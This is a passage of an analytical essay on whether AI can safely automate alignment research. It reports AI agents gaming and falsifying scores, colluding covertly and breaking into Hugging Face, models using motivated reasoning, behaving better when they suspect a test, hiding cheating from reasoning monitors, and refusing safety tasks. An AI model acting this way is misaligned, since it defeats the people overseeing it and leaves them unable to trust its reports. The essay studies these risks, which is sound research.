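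The models' written reasoning did not reliably reveal the problem either. Depending on the model, only 11 to 57% of the runs with an attack contained any explicit thought about real-world harm. Mythos 5 also justified its actions with bad arguments more often than the other models. For instance, it inferred that the maintainer was an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, although many human programmers use such assistants. All of the clearly invalid arguments the researchers found supported the convenient conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. They call this motivated reasoning and warn that it could mislead systems that monitor a model's reasoning for signs of misbehaviour.

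For alignment research, the difference between what an AI says it would do and what it does may matter more than the attack itself. A developer who asks an AI doing research whether it would tamper with an experiment may get an honest and correct answer that does not predict what the AI will do twenty hours into a frustrating task. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that alignment training may carry over less well to long, difficult tasks than to direct questions.

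A large group of OpenAI's agents carried out the break-in at Hugging Face, also in July, and coordinated it among themselves. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated it with Redwood Research. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents had discovered a way to communicate, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

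Many of these agents had mistakenly been given impossible tasks, and they worked together to find ways to fool the program that would score them. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how that program worked. They recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task. Some were willing to ruin their own chances of a good score to produce information for the group. About 7% of the transcripts the investigators examined contained records that agents had successfully falsified, always on a small scale. Where agents explained why they wanted to alter the records, they were trying to trick the automated scorer, not people.

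These conditions resemble those a developer would create to automate alignment research, with thousands of agents working in parallel towards measured results on problems that may have no solution. Developers might also hope to have copies of an AI check one another's work, but this safeguard is weaker if the copies are inclined to help their peers cheat.

### Reasons to trust current models

Severe incidents are rare compared with how much work AI systems do. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four earlier cases in which Claude models accessed outside systems without authorisation. The company searched roughly 481 million transcripts for more. Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that a first scan had flagged for signs of internet access, and found no other case as severe. But the search would not have caught the overselling that Greenblatt describes,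 and it relied on the judgement of the kind of model under investigation. Less severe misbehaviour is common, at least in tests that push models hard. UK AISI's *Updates on AISI's work* lists a July 2026 finding of cheating in all of the institute's cyber capability evaluations.

*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) tested whether four models would sabotage AI safety research and found no confirmed case. However, two Claude models often refused safety-relevant tasks. Refusals make an AI less useful, but they are much easier to notice than sabotage.

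Leike based his optimism on progress made in 2025. Anthropic measures alignment mainly with automated audits, in which one AI system puts a model in situations that might tempt it to misbehave, such as an imminent shutdown, and another judges how it behaved. Claude's results improved a great deal between May and November of that year. Leike considered whether the models had simply learned to recognise tests. When Anthropic removed a set of training data that had made Opus 4.5 more likely to suspect it was being tested, the model became less suspicious and also behaved better. He concluded that test awareness played only a minor part in the improvement.

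That was good evidence about Opus 4.5, but later models are harder to assess. Claude Opus 5.5 never attacked in the simulations based on the July incident. Järviniemi and colleagues think this may be partly because it wrote more often that it might be undergoing an alignment test. They left OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra out of that experiment because it recognised the simulations too often for the results to be very informative. GPT-6 Astra attacked more often than earlier OpenAI models in a separate set of simulations.

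Leike also makes an argument that does not depend on audits. He argues that alignment researchers will be able to understand the work of a human-level automated researcher because it is in their own field. He also expects such a researcher to emerge through many small improvements to existing models, which would let developers adapt their safeguards as it develops. If he is right, people can safely use an imperfectly aligned AI as long as they can follow what it is doing. The models of 2026 seem to be in roughly this position. People can trust them with research whose results they can check and inside computer systems that limit the damage. The models are already unreliable for research that experts struggle to evaluate, even though there is little sign that they pursue hidden aims.

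### How much research the interval could hold

Even if AI becomes useful before it becomes unsafe to trust, the time between the two may be short. If it lasted six months and AI did the work of 2,000 human researchers throughout, that would add 1,000 researcher-years.

How much that helps depends on how much research alignment needs. In the earlier illustration, alignment needed between 1,000 and 10 million researcher-years, and people alone could supply 10,000, which gave them a 25% chance of success. The same model gives the following results when AI adds to their work.

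| Length of interval | Human researchers AI is equivalent to | Researcher-years added | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI help | 0 | 0 | 25% |
| Six months | 2,000 | 1,000 | 26% |
| Two years | 2,000 | 4,000 | 29% |
| Six months | 50,000 | 25,000 | 39% |
| Two years | 50,000 | 100,000 | 51% |

An extra 1,000 researcher-years thus raises the chance of success by only about one percentage point. It would help more if people could contribute only 2,000 researcher-years by themselves instead of 10,000, raising the chance from about 8% to 12%. But a large improvement requires years between AI becoming useful and becoming unsafe to trust, a very large AI workforce, or both.

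The table makes short intervals look more useful than they are, because it counts 50,000 researchers working for six months as equal to 12,500 working for two years. Some experiments take months to run, and researchers often need the results of one before they can design the next. The number of agents also differs from the number of researchers they can replace, since thousands of agents may replace only a few hundred people if much of their output needs careful checking.

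The point at which AI becomes unsafe to trust depends on people's methods for checking it, and research can improve those methods. If the first 1,000 researcher-years produced a better way to detect cheating or test awareness, people might be able to use somewhat more capable AI systems. This may be the best use of early AI labour if the interval between AI becoming useful and becoming unsafe to trust is short.

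### Pausing to use AI researchers

People could also lengthen the interval by slowing AI development during it. A central proposal of *AI 2040* is to pause development at a high level of capability, use the existing AI systems to research alignment, and only then continue. Capabilities don't advance during a pause, so the interval can last as long as the pause does.

If developers stop advancing AI too early, it will speed up their engineering but not the conceptual work that may be holding them back. If they stop too late, their research will depend on AI they can't trust. They would have to judge the right moment from audits and incidents like those of 2026, which have been hard to interpret.

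A pause also has to include everyone who could build dangerous AI. Yudkowsky argues in *AGI Ruin* that even if all the leading companies refrained from building it, this would only delay the danger unless progress in computer hardware and software stopped worldwide. He expects that two years after one developer becomes able to destroy the world, five others will be able to as well. If so, a pause by one company gives it at most about two years to use its AI for alignment research.

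Nicholas Decker, an economics blogger, doubts that countries and companies would cooperate on a pause, but he mainly objects that a pause would achieve little. He sees alignment research as the same thing as capability research, because both fix particular faults in a system. He compares this to aviation safety, where engineers have no grand theory of why aircraft crash. When they find that metal fatigue in an engine caused an accident, they make inspections mandatory, and they also test for faults before anything goes wrong. Decker believes that AI researchers will likewise discover nothing deep without contact with the systems themselves, and he expects alignment to happen by default as they fix one problem after another.

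Decker and Yudkowsky both doubt that people can learn enough about future systems by studying present ones. They draw opposite conclusions because Decker assumes that people will be able to notice and survive each new problem. His comparison with aircraft fits the simple fixes that worked on Claude in 2025, but it fits less well when a model behaves better because it suspects a test. Metal fatigue leaves the same cracks whether or not an inspector is coming, so engineers can learn something about the next flight from a clean inspection.

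Researchers in a pause would still have the most capable systems yet built, and far more time to study them than competition normally allows, but they would not have the next generation. Yudkowsky grants that people can try to produce the problems of future systems deliberately in weaker ones. For this to help, they have to foresee the dangerous problems, recreate them in the right form, and find solutions that still work on the more capable AI. A pause gives people and the AIs doing research with them more time for all of this, but they cannot find out whether the solutions carry over until development resumes.

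## Which alignment research tasks can be automated first

The value of any period in which AI is both useful and trustworthy depends on which alignment research tasks AI can do during it. AI will not take over all of these tasks at once, and the best guide to the order is how people check the results.

### Sorting tasks by how people check them

Carlsmith divides research into three classes. In the simplest, which he calls "number go up", the main question is whether a measurement improved. For example, a developer counts how often a model cheats on a fixed set of coding tasks, changes the training, and counts again. In "normal science", researchers ask whether an experiment was well designed, what its results mean and what they predict. They may disagree, but further experiments or mathematics can usually settle the disagreement. In "conceptual research", experiments and proofs can't settle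 a question by the time someone needs an answer, so people have to rely on thinking and arguing. Carlsmith's examples include philosophy, futurism and some political debates.

Research is classified here by how its results can be checked, not by how much original thought it takes. Einstein's theory of relativity was a conceptual breakthrough, but it is not conceptual research in this sense because people could test its predictions and check its mathematics. A question can also change class. For example, the idea that an AI might behave well in training to hide other aims began as pure theory, and researchers can now run experiments on it.

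A related scale runs from crisp tasks, which have clear success criteria on which experts reliably agree, to fuzzy tasks, which lack clear success criteria. Improving a number is usually crisp, conceptual research is usually fuzzy, and normal science lies in between. The following table gives approximate positions on this scale for seven alignment tasks, most of them based on Carlsmith's examples.

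| Task | Class | How people can check the result | Crisp or fuzzy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make a model cheat less often on coding tests | Improving a number | Count the cheating before and after | Crisp |
| Train a strong model well using a weaker model's supervision | Improving a number | Score the strong model on questions with known answers | Crisp |
| Find an aim that other researchers have hidden in a model | Normal science | Compare the finding with the aim they planted | Fairly crisp |
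| Explain which internal parts of a model produce a behaviour | Normal science | Alter those parts and see whether the behaviour changes as predicted | In between |
| Explain why training on insecure code makes a model misbehave in other ways | Normal science | Vary the training and test what each explanation predicts | In between |
| Define what makes a system an agent | Conceptual | Prove what follows from the definition, then argue about whether it fits real systems | Fuzzy |
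| Judge from all the evidence whether the next AI system is safe | Conceptual | Argue about it, because the real test comes too late | Fuzzy |

A precise measurement can obscure a vaguer question. Carlsmith cites an experiment by Baker and colleagues (2025), who trained a model not to express bad intentions in its written reasoning. The training hid the model's cheating without removing it, so anyone who only counted the stated bad intentions would have seen an improvement. An AI that is excellent at improving such measurements therefore aligns a model only if somebody has chosen the right thing to measure.

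### Why training favours tasks that a program can score

Developers improve a model at a task mainly by letting it try many times, scoring each attempt, and adjusting the model to make attempts like the better ones more likely. A program can score millions of attempts cheaply and consistently. Human experts are slow and expensive, and they disagree most about the fuzzy tasks.

A program can score many AI research tasks. In the podcast episode *Ryan Greenblatt – Human level AIs might build runaway superintelligences by 2032*, Greenblatt told Dwarkesh Patel that companies can have a model train a much smaller one on as few as eight chips, score the larger model on how good the small one becomes, and then do the same with systems that classify images or generate video. He thinks such work suits AI even better than mathematics in one respect, because someone trying to make training twice as fast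 can measure when they are halfway there, whereas it may be impossible to tell how close an unfinished proof is to success.

The skills a model learns on small tasks also have to carry over to large ones. Greenblatt expected this transfer to work fairly well but not perfectly. He thought models could already match mediocre machine-learning researchers but lacked good researchers' intuition about which experiments to run and how to set them up.

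Automatic scores can also leave out much of what people want. METR's *June August 2025 progress report* (2025) describes an AI agent that worked on a small set of real software tasks. Its code often passed all the automatic tests but very rarely passed a manual review. Models have improved a great deal since then, but training on test results still improves only what the tests measure and whatever else happens to improve along with it.

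Carlsmith adds that alignment research is harder to automate because the field is young, so there are few examples of excellent work to train on and few experts to give feedback. Automating any particular task also takes a lot of unglamorous effort, such as building tools and fixing training problems, and somebody has to decide that alignment is worth that effort.

He takes some comfort in other sciences having similar problems. Companies want AI that can cure cancer, and that work also requires judging whether a hypothesis is promising. Methods for getting AI to make these judgments in biology might also work for much of alignment research. But companies may automate AI research long before biology. They may also get AI to do fuzzy work by training it on crisp tasks until its general abilities are good enough. That could require a much more capable system, so AI might become useful for conceptual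 research only after it has become unsafe to trust.

### Proofs that a computer can check

Mathematics shows how far AI can go when checking is reliable. Mathematicians can write a proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check that every step follows from the axioms. The computer accepts or rejects the proof regardless of its length or author.

In October 2026, AI systems at OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, on which much of theoretical computer science relied. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether variables can be set to true or false so that they satisfy a list of conditions, each involving up to three variables. There are 2ⁿ ways to set *n* variables, and the hypothesis held that the worst-case solving time must grow exponentially with *n*. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) presents an algorithm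 whose running time has an exponent that grows more slowly than *n*. An internal Claude model discovered the result, which has a Lean proof. Anthropic labelled the paper as mainly AI-generated and said that humans understood "some parts" of it.

People can rely on a proof they only partly understand, but they still have to check that it proves what they meant. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, the computer scientist Stefan Szeider checked OpenAI's version and confirmed that the Lean statement correctly expresses the intended result, with a somewhat weaker bound. He also calculated that the algorithm tries every possibility unless the input has at least 2^131071 variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store. The refutation is important for theory, but the algorithm has no practical use. The Lean proof doesn't show this because the theorem is not about practical use.

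The month before, Anthropic had published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which holds that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when *n* is greater than 2. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026), Claude worked largely by itself for 11 days and wrote 13 million lines of Lean, including proofs of 29,500 intermediate theorems. Xena's *FLT* (2026), a blog post by a mathematician who had been working on a formal proof himself, explains that Claude followed a 1995 account of the original argument. Unlike the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, then, the Fermat proof doesn't show that AI can discover important mathematics, but it does show that many agents can complete an enormous project together.

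The agents did not manage this at first. *姚班校友主导，Claude攻克费马大定理首个完整形式化证明*, an article from the Chinese technology outlet 量子位, reports that they lost track of the project as it grew and that their early attempts produced only about 7% of the final code, excluding boilerplate. They did much better on a platform that split the proof into a network of smaller theorems and showed which ones still needed work. At the end, a program confirmed that the theorem they had proved was identical to the version in Lean's standard mathematical library.

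Few alignment projects can be divided among agents as neatly as formal mathematics, where one agent can safely build on another's theorem because a computer has checked the proof. If an agent reports that it has found out why a model deceives its testers, no program can confirm the explanation, and a mistake can spread to everything that other agents build on it.

Patel also questioned how much AI's success in mathematics proves. He said AI had solved many well-defined problems but had not come up with anything like group theory, a new way of thinking that opened up a whole field. Greenblatt replied that AI systems already find small new ideas while working on proofs and keep getting better at it. He also thinks machine learning depends much less on deep ideas than mathematics does. That is encouraging for alignment tasks that resemble ordinary machine learning, but finding a good definition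 of agency may be more like inventing group theory than finding a faster training method.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Success is less clear-cut in AI companies' own research than in a Lean proof, but much of that research aims at measurable improvements. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI is speeding this research up. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's staff worked at the company for over eleven weeks, studied internal data and held about fifteen interviews. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the true figure was closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

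The published estimate uses an index that combines many test scores into one measure of capability. Since October 2025, the index has risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data give between 1.1 and 2.9, and including other companies' models gives 1.4. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that an earlier estimate was about 1.7, and that without the unreleased models, someone could still argue that the underlying rate of progress had not changed.

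METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, and is confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training is not the cause. But AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training by itself.

Outsiders cannot check much of this. Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. According to Bot Mutiny, the missing material includes important intermediate measurements, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details about bottlenecks and forecasts. Lorica (2026) writes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but readers cannot see the analysis behind this finding.

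Anthropic may have been slow to recognise the change. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the models the company had on 15 July posed little risk of catastrophe, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

For alignment, the biggest gap in the assessment is that METR measured only progress in capabilities. METR had planned to check how Anthropic divides its computing power between capabilities and safety, but Anthropic dropped this part of the study before METR reached a conclusion. Much of the evidence also comes from tasks with clear answers, as Lorica points out. The assessment is therefore strong evidence that AI speeds up research when people can score the results, but it doesn't estimate the effect on other research.

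### How slow tasks limit the total

The tenfold limit on the gain from automating 90% of research ignored the time that the AI itself needs. When AI speeds up a share *p* of the work by a factor *s* and people do the rest at the old pace, the speed-up for the whole is

*1 / ((1 − p) + p/s).*

Suppose AI can do 60% of alignment work 20 times as fast as people, and none of the rest. A project that used to take 100 days then takes 43, with 40 for the work people still do and 3 for the automated work, so it goes 2.3 times as fast. If AI can do 90% of capabilities research 20 times as fast, a 100-day project takes 14.5 days, which is 6.9 times as fast. These shares are illustrations, since nobody has measured them.

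Speeding up AI from 20 to 100 times human speed on the tasks it can already do would hardly help. The alignment project would still take 40.6 days. If AI could instead do 80% of the work at 20 times human speed, the project would take 24 days.

Researchers can partly avoid such limits by changing how they work. When experiments become easy to run, researchers can try ten ideas instead of spending a week choosing the best one. This works for normal science but helps little with conceptual questions that no available experiment can answer.

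METR's result also implies that AI is speeding up researchers' work by much more than a factor of two. Cotra (2026), who works at METR but was not involved in the assessment, makes a rough estimate in three steps in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*.

1. AI capabilities improve through better algorithms and through more computing power for training. If only the algorithms improve faster, they have to improve about two to three times as fast to double the overall rate of progress.
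2. Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If both matter equally and the computing power doesn't grow any faster, doubling the rate of discovery requires four times as much labour, and tripling it requires nine times as much.
3. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so sustaining the pace takes still more labour. Cotra settles on a speed-up of about ten times, with a lot of uncertainty.

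Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times. Cotra compares this to giving every researcher ten days to work for each calendar day. Hiring ten times as many people would achieve less, because people on large teams slow each other down.

Her model offers some hope for alignment because, as Carlsmith points out, alignment experiments often need much less computing power than capability experiments. When labour and computing power matter equally, ten times as much labour makes research only 3.2 times as fast. When labour accounts for 80% and computing power for 20%, the same increase makes research 6.3 times as fast. This advantage would shrink if alignment researchers had to train large models from scratch, for example to test whether a different kind of early training prevents scheming.

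If AI still speeds up capabilities research more than alignment research, its help with alignment can be valuable even as the overall chance of success falls. In the earlier illustration, people could do 10,000 researcher-years of work before superintelligence arrived, which gave them a 25% chance of success. Suppose AI makes capabilities research 6.9 times as fast and superintelligence arrives that much sooner. People working on alignment without AI would have time for only 1,450 researcher-years, and their chance would drop to 4%. If AI also makes alignment research 2.3 times as fast, they get the equivalent of about 3,400 researcher-years and a 13% chance. That is more than triple their chance without AI help, but only about half their chance if AI sped up neither kind of research.

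This example probably exaggerates the danger. The supply of chips limits how fast capabilities can grow, and METR estimates that Anthropic's progress has doubled, not increased sevenfold.

### Whether the first tasks are enough

This suggests a new version of the objection that AI-assisted research works only where alignment is easy. AI will first automate tasks with clear scores, such as reducing the measured rate of bad behaviour. In an easy world, alignment may require only such work. In a middle world, people may also need a new approach, or a way to tell whether good test results will still be meaningful for the next system. If AI can't yet help with this additional work, it will be most useful in the easy world, where people need less help.

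The extra research that a middle world needs could be of any kind. The argument depends on middle worlds being hard because people lack ideas, but some may be hard because there are too many experiments for people to run. If researchers had a promising method but needed to test it in 50,000 situations, AI could make the project succeed by running those tests, without having any original ideas.

Carlsmith expects that reaching an aligned superintelligence will take both empirical and conceptual work. But he is cautiously optimistic that building an alignment MVP won't require major conceptual advances that people cannot test. He thinks it will mostly take a lot of empirical research like that already under way. He doesn't think this is circular, since people can build an AI that does physics without first doing a lot of physics themselves. Byrnes identified this as an important disagreement,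 though he thought he might be imagining a more capable MVP than Carlsmith was.

In a second challenge, a reader argued that normal science depends on conceptual work. The reader had found two estimates of how long nerve cells take to reabsorb certain chemical messengers, one of about 1 millisecond and the other of about 10. Repeating the experiments would only confirm both numbers. To resolve the conflict, somebody had to realise that one experiment was actually measuring how quickly the chemical leaves the gap between two cells. The reader suspected that some empirical alignment research contains the same kind of mistake.

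Carlsmith agreed that science takes a lot of conceptual thinking, but replied that people can plausibly test an explanation once an AI suggests it, which they can't do with what he calls conceptual research. He also expects companies to train AI to have conceptual insights because every science needs them. This is a good answer if the AI comes up with the right explanation. If nobody thinks of it, a team can produce thousands of repeatable results and misunderstand what they mean.

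### Using automated experiments to improve the rest

Carlsmith's main reply to the new version of the objection is that empirical work can help to automate conceptual work. Once AI can do empirical alignment research as well as top human experts, people can use large amounts of it to improve their methods for judging everything else. He suggests several experiments that start from questions with known answers:

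- Two AIs debate a question, one arguing for the true answer and the other for a false one, to see whether a judge who knows little about the subject can pick the right side.
- Researchers keep recent results in string theory out of an AI's training data. Physicists from other fields then try to reproduce the results with the AI's help.
- Researchers put subtle mistakes into philosophical arguments and find people who miss them. They then test whether AI help lets those people spot the mistakes.
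- An AI forecasts events that happened after its training data ends, so researchers can check its predictions at once.

Researchers can also study the AI that produces the work. For example, if they can grade easy and medium physics problems but not hard ones, they can train an AI on the easy problems and test it on the medium ones. This gives them some evidence about how it will do on the hard ones. Tools for reading a model's internal workings could also help. If researchers could use them to tell that an AI was trying its best to be accurate, they would have more reason to trust work they couldn't check directly.

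AI could run many such experiments and propose new ones. Progress on crisp tasks could then gradually turn fuzzy tasks into ones that people know how to check, which would raise the share of alignment work that AI can speed up. In the earlier example, raising that share from 60% to 80% would make alignment research 4.2 times as fast instead of 2.3 times.

The weak point is generalizing from questions with known answers to questions without them. Carlsmith admits these experiments are harder to run in the fields most like conceptual alignment research, because experts there often disagree about the answers. He hopes to use narrower questions on which experts agree more, such as whether a philosophical objection is forceful. He also assumes the AI isn't scheming. A scheming AI could mislead people about the questions they can't check by behaving well on every question they can.

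Empirical work also takes time to pay off, and capabilities may advance in the meantime. One commenter on the essay argued that capabilities research may be easier to automate, however hard people work on automating alignment. Developers can ultimately judge progress on capabilities by objective measures such as revenue, but they can judge alignment only through human opinion, which may be wrong. They can also recover from most failures in capabilities research, whereas a serious mistake about alignment could be irreversible.

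Revenue is a slow and crude signal for an individual research decision, so capabilities and alignment research differ less in everyday work than the contrast suggests. But they do differ in how much harm mistakes cause, and Carlsmith agreed that capabilities research could well be inherently easier to automate. The commenter concluded that society needs norms or laws to slow capabilities research, and Carlsmith also wants restraint, even if automated alignment research works. The case for automating empirical work first is therefore much stronger if developers hold back capabilities long enough to use the results.

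## Whether people can tell good alignment research from bad

Where no program can score a piece of research, AI help is only as useful as people's judgement of the results. Leike thinks people can judge well enough. In his 2023 talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, he said that, as a general principle, work is easier to evaluate than to produce. Spectators can see who is winning a game they couldn't play at that level, and shoppers can choose a smartphone without knowing how to build one. He granted some exceptions, including a few in cryptography, but did not count alignment research among them.

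### The strong claim and the weak claim

In the 2022 discussion of his proposal for an alignment MVP, Leike distinguished two versions of this idea. In the strong version, people can tell every good alignment proposal from every bad one, or at least never accept a bad one. Rejecting good proposals matters less, because developers can use more computing power to generate others. If the strong version were true, ordinary human feedback should be enough to train an alignment MVP. Leike thought the strong version was probably false, though he wasn't certain of that for the first AI systems able to do useful alignment research.

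The weak version is only that people with AI help are better at evaluating proposals than at producing them. Leike was fairly optimistic about this version. In his talk he sorted tasks into levels. People can evaluate a level 1 task alone. They can evaluate a level 2 task with an assistant that does only level 1 work, such as pointing out possible bugs. Level 2 alignment research would have no flaws that people could recognise once somebody showed them. Evaluating a level 3 task requires a level 2 assistant, and so on.

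Leike himself described the main difficulty, which is that people have to know which level a task is on, and an AI may understand that better than they do. It could then behave well on everything they can check and do as it likes on the rest.

The plan needs a claim between the two versions. Reviewers don't have to be perfect, since later work can expose some of their mistakes. But the weak version only compares the ability to judge proposals with the ability to write them, and both could be poor. It would hold for a reviewer who could never write a sound proposal and judged other people's only slightly better than chance.

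### How good the reviewers have to be

What matters is how often an accepted proposal is good. If *g* is the share of all proposals that are good, and reviewers pass a share *a* of the good ones and a share *b* of the bad ones, then

*share of accepted proposals that are good = g × a / (g × a + (1 − g) × b).*

Suppose 1% of 10,000 proposals are good, and reviewers pass 90% of the good ones and 5% of the bad ones. They accept 90 good proposals and 495 bad ones, so only 15% of the accepted proposals are good. The table shows how this percentage changes with the reviewers' error rate and the percentage of good proposals among those they receive.

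| Bad proposals that reviewers pass | Accepted proposals that are good, if 1% of all proposals are good | The same, if 30% of all proposals are good |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 90% | 99.7% |
| 5% | 15% | 89% |
| 50% | 2% | 44% |

Passing 5% of bad work would be respectable in most fields. That error rate is low enough when nearly a third of the proposals are sound, but far too high when only one in a hundred is.

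If a second group of reviewers is as accurate as the first and makes its mistakes independently, 77% of the proposals that pass both groups are good. A third such group raises this to 98%. But if the same persuasive error fools everyone, the figure stays at 15%. This is a serious worry when the extra reviewers are copies of one AI model or people who learned the subject from the same papers.

Reviewers also need something to check. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni et al., 2026) examined 24 automated research systems, most of them for AI research. Developers had released the code for 83% of the systems, but had released the random seeds or execution records needed to reproduce a run for only 38%.

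### What happens when an AI aims at approval

Wentworth objected in the 2022 discussion that rewarding an AI for proposals that look promising to a reviewer also rewards it for fooling the reviewer. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure becomes a worse guide once somebody optimises for it. The AI learns to write the kind of bad proposal that reviewers approve, so *b* in the formula rises.

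Another participant supposed, for illustration, that of all possible texts 10,000 bits long, 2^200 are alignment proposals that look promising to a human reviewer, and 2^100 of those are correct. An AI that picked at random among the promising ones would be right about once in 10^30 attempts. Selecting more strictly for appearance can't help, because all of these proposals already look good. To find the correct ones, the AI must have its own tendency to seek the truth, as honest human researchers already do.

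Someone asked whether such proposals would survive a week of study by Christiano. The participant guessed that more scrutiny would reduce the number of persuasive proposals, from 2^300 in a training loop to 2^250 after Christiano had thought for a day and 2^150 after five years. Even then, there would be about 10^15 persuasive proposals for every correct one.

Christiano replied that the count applies equally to people. If a person tries to write something that looks like good alignment work, it implies that nearly everything they could write is persuasive and bad. It also gives the same answer however skilled the reviewers are, until they are almost perfect, which he thought was obviously wrong. He found it more useful to imagine giving the work to sociopathic humans. If reviewers look only briefly, fooling them is clearly easier than doing the work. If they take longer and have well-informed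 critics to point out holes, he expected doing good work to become easier than fooling them quite quickly, though this would depend on the kind of work.

Wentworth answered that human authors can observe their own thinking, which gives them reasons to trust a proposal beyond how it reads. Faking a whole thought process is hard for a person, but an AI may think so differently from people that inventing a readable line of argument is easier for it than actually reasoning that way.

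Christiano seems right that the numbers alone prove little, since neither people nor AI systems choose at random among persuasive texts. Still, once all the remaining candidates look equally good to reviewers, whether the one they get is correct depends only on how the AI searched.

An experiment with small models shows how quickly *b* can rise. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained language models on school mathematics problems, rewarding them whenever another model, the judge, approved a solution. The judge was given the problem and the solution but not the correct answer. Wang set each judge's pass mark so that it initially passed 80% of correct solutions. With one judge, the share of wrong solutions that passed rose from 27% to 86% during training, while the trained model's accuracy on new problems fell from 33% to 25%. With a stronger judge from the same family,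 the share rose from 16% to 47% and accuracy didn't change.

The wrong solutions were fluent and often nearly right. The stronger judge accepted one in which every step was correct except the last, where the model added 5, 8 and 28 and got 31.

If only 1% of solutions were right, a solution approved by the first judge would initially have a 3% chance of being right. After training, that chance would fall to about 1%, even if the judge now approved every right solution, so its approval would carry almost no information. Wang's judges were small and never learned from their mistakes, whereas human reviewers could. But their job was easier than reviewing alignment research, because school mathematics has definite answers.

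### What cryptography shows

One participant in the same discussion thought people are too easily convinced by informal arguments with hidden flaws, and cited the history of philosophy and cryptography as evidence. Christiano disagreed about cryptography. He had no doubt that recognising a good cipher is easier than designing one, and that recognising an attack is easier than finding one. People often misjudge ciphers, but that doesn't make judging them as hard as designing them.

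The other participant then brought up AES, a widely used encryption standard. Given what people already knew about attacks, designing it may have taken about a tenth of the effort that had gone into learning what makes a cipher good. Even so, nobody can prove that AES is secure. If somebody found a way to recognise a secure cipher for certain, designing one would be trivial by comparison.

Both points can be true, because they concern different judgements. A cryptographer can usually confirm an attack that somebody demonstrates, but can't easily confirm that no attack exists. Alignment researchers face both tasks. They have to recognise flaws that another person or an AI points out in order to make progress, and Leike's level 2 requires this ability. Before declaring a method safe for superintelligence, they also have to be confident that nobody has missed a fatal flaw.

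Wentworth also thought that checking is easy in mathematics and physics because those fields have precise formulations of their main concepts, and that alignment doesn't yet have such formulations. Christiano replied that people can recognise a good formulation more easily than they can come up with one, and placed alignment somewhere in the middle. Two years later, in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024), Wentworth guessed that most of their disagreement about AI comes from their different views on how easy verification is. He wrote that delegating alignment to AI would make total sense if he thought verification was generally easy. One commenter thought this exaggerated Christiano's view, since Christiano considers it hard to verify even whether a job candidate is good.

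### The client and the expert

Wentworth argued his side in *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?* (2023). He starts from a comic video in which a client asks an expert for seven red lines, all perpendicular, some in green ink and some in transparent ink. The expert tries to explain that nobody can draw them, but the client concludes that the job is possible in principle. Wentworth argues that people who hand alignment to an AI would be in the client's position.

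In Wentworth's example, someone asks a language model whether people will be happy with the results of a plan. The model only produces the text that would usually follow such a question. A colleague inspects the model's internals and correctly reports that it isn't trying to deceive anybody. Their boss then decides to trust the model's answer, although that answer had nothing to do with whether the plan would work. Wentworth expects real failures to be subtler.

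A client like this also can't solve the problem by hiring better experts, because recognising an expert takes some expertise. Training an AI has the same difficulty, since people who can't tell expert work from a good imitation will reward both. They can't improve by trial and error either if they never notice the errors. Wentworth advises people to learn more themselves about aligning AI much smarter than they are. He thinks even partial knowledge would make them better clients.

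A later reviewer of the essay thought it neglected the main reason for hope, which is that an idea is easier to understand than to invent. Developers could train an AI to explain its work as helpfully as possible. But the reviewer objected that developers would have to trust that the training carried over to alignment research, where they couldn't test it, and that a reckless company might follow a reckless plan from its own AI. A company that moved one step at a time and reflected at length on each proposal might still benefit, but it would need safeguards against deception that nobody yet knew how to build.

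The comparison fits some kinds of work better than others. Alignment researchers know far more about training experiments than the client knows about geometry, so they can often spot a bad experiment. But when an AI tells them how to align a system unlike any that exists, they are much closer to the client's position.

### Sloppy work or sabotage

An AI can mislead such a client without intending to deceive anyone. In *The Case Against AI Control Research* (2025), Wentworth argues that sloppy work is more likely to lead to disaster than sabotage is. He is criticising research on AI control, which studies how to keep an AI from doing serious harm even if it is trying to. He thinks that most of the danger comes from superintelligence, and that the first AIs able to transform research will fail mainly by not solving that problem.

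He describes a company that asks such an AI how to align superintelligence. The AI produces a proposal with a flaw nobody notices, and the company can't safely test it because that would mean building a superintelligence. If a researcher asks the AI to attack its own proposal, it may just supply more arguments that sound good. Another researcher might correctly conclude that the AI isn't scheming, but the proposal would still be flawed.

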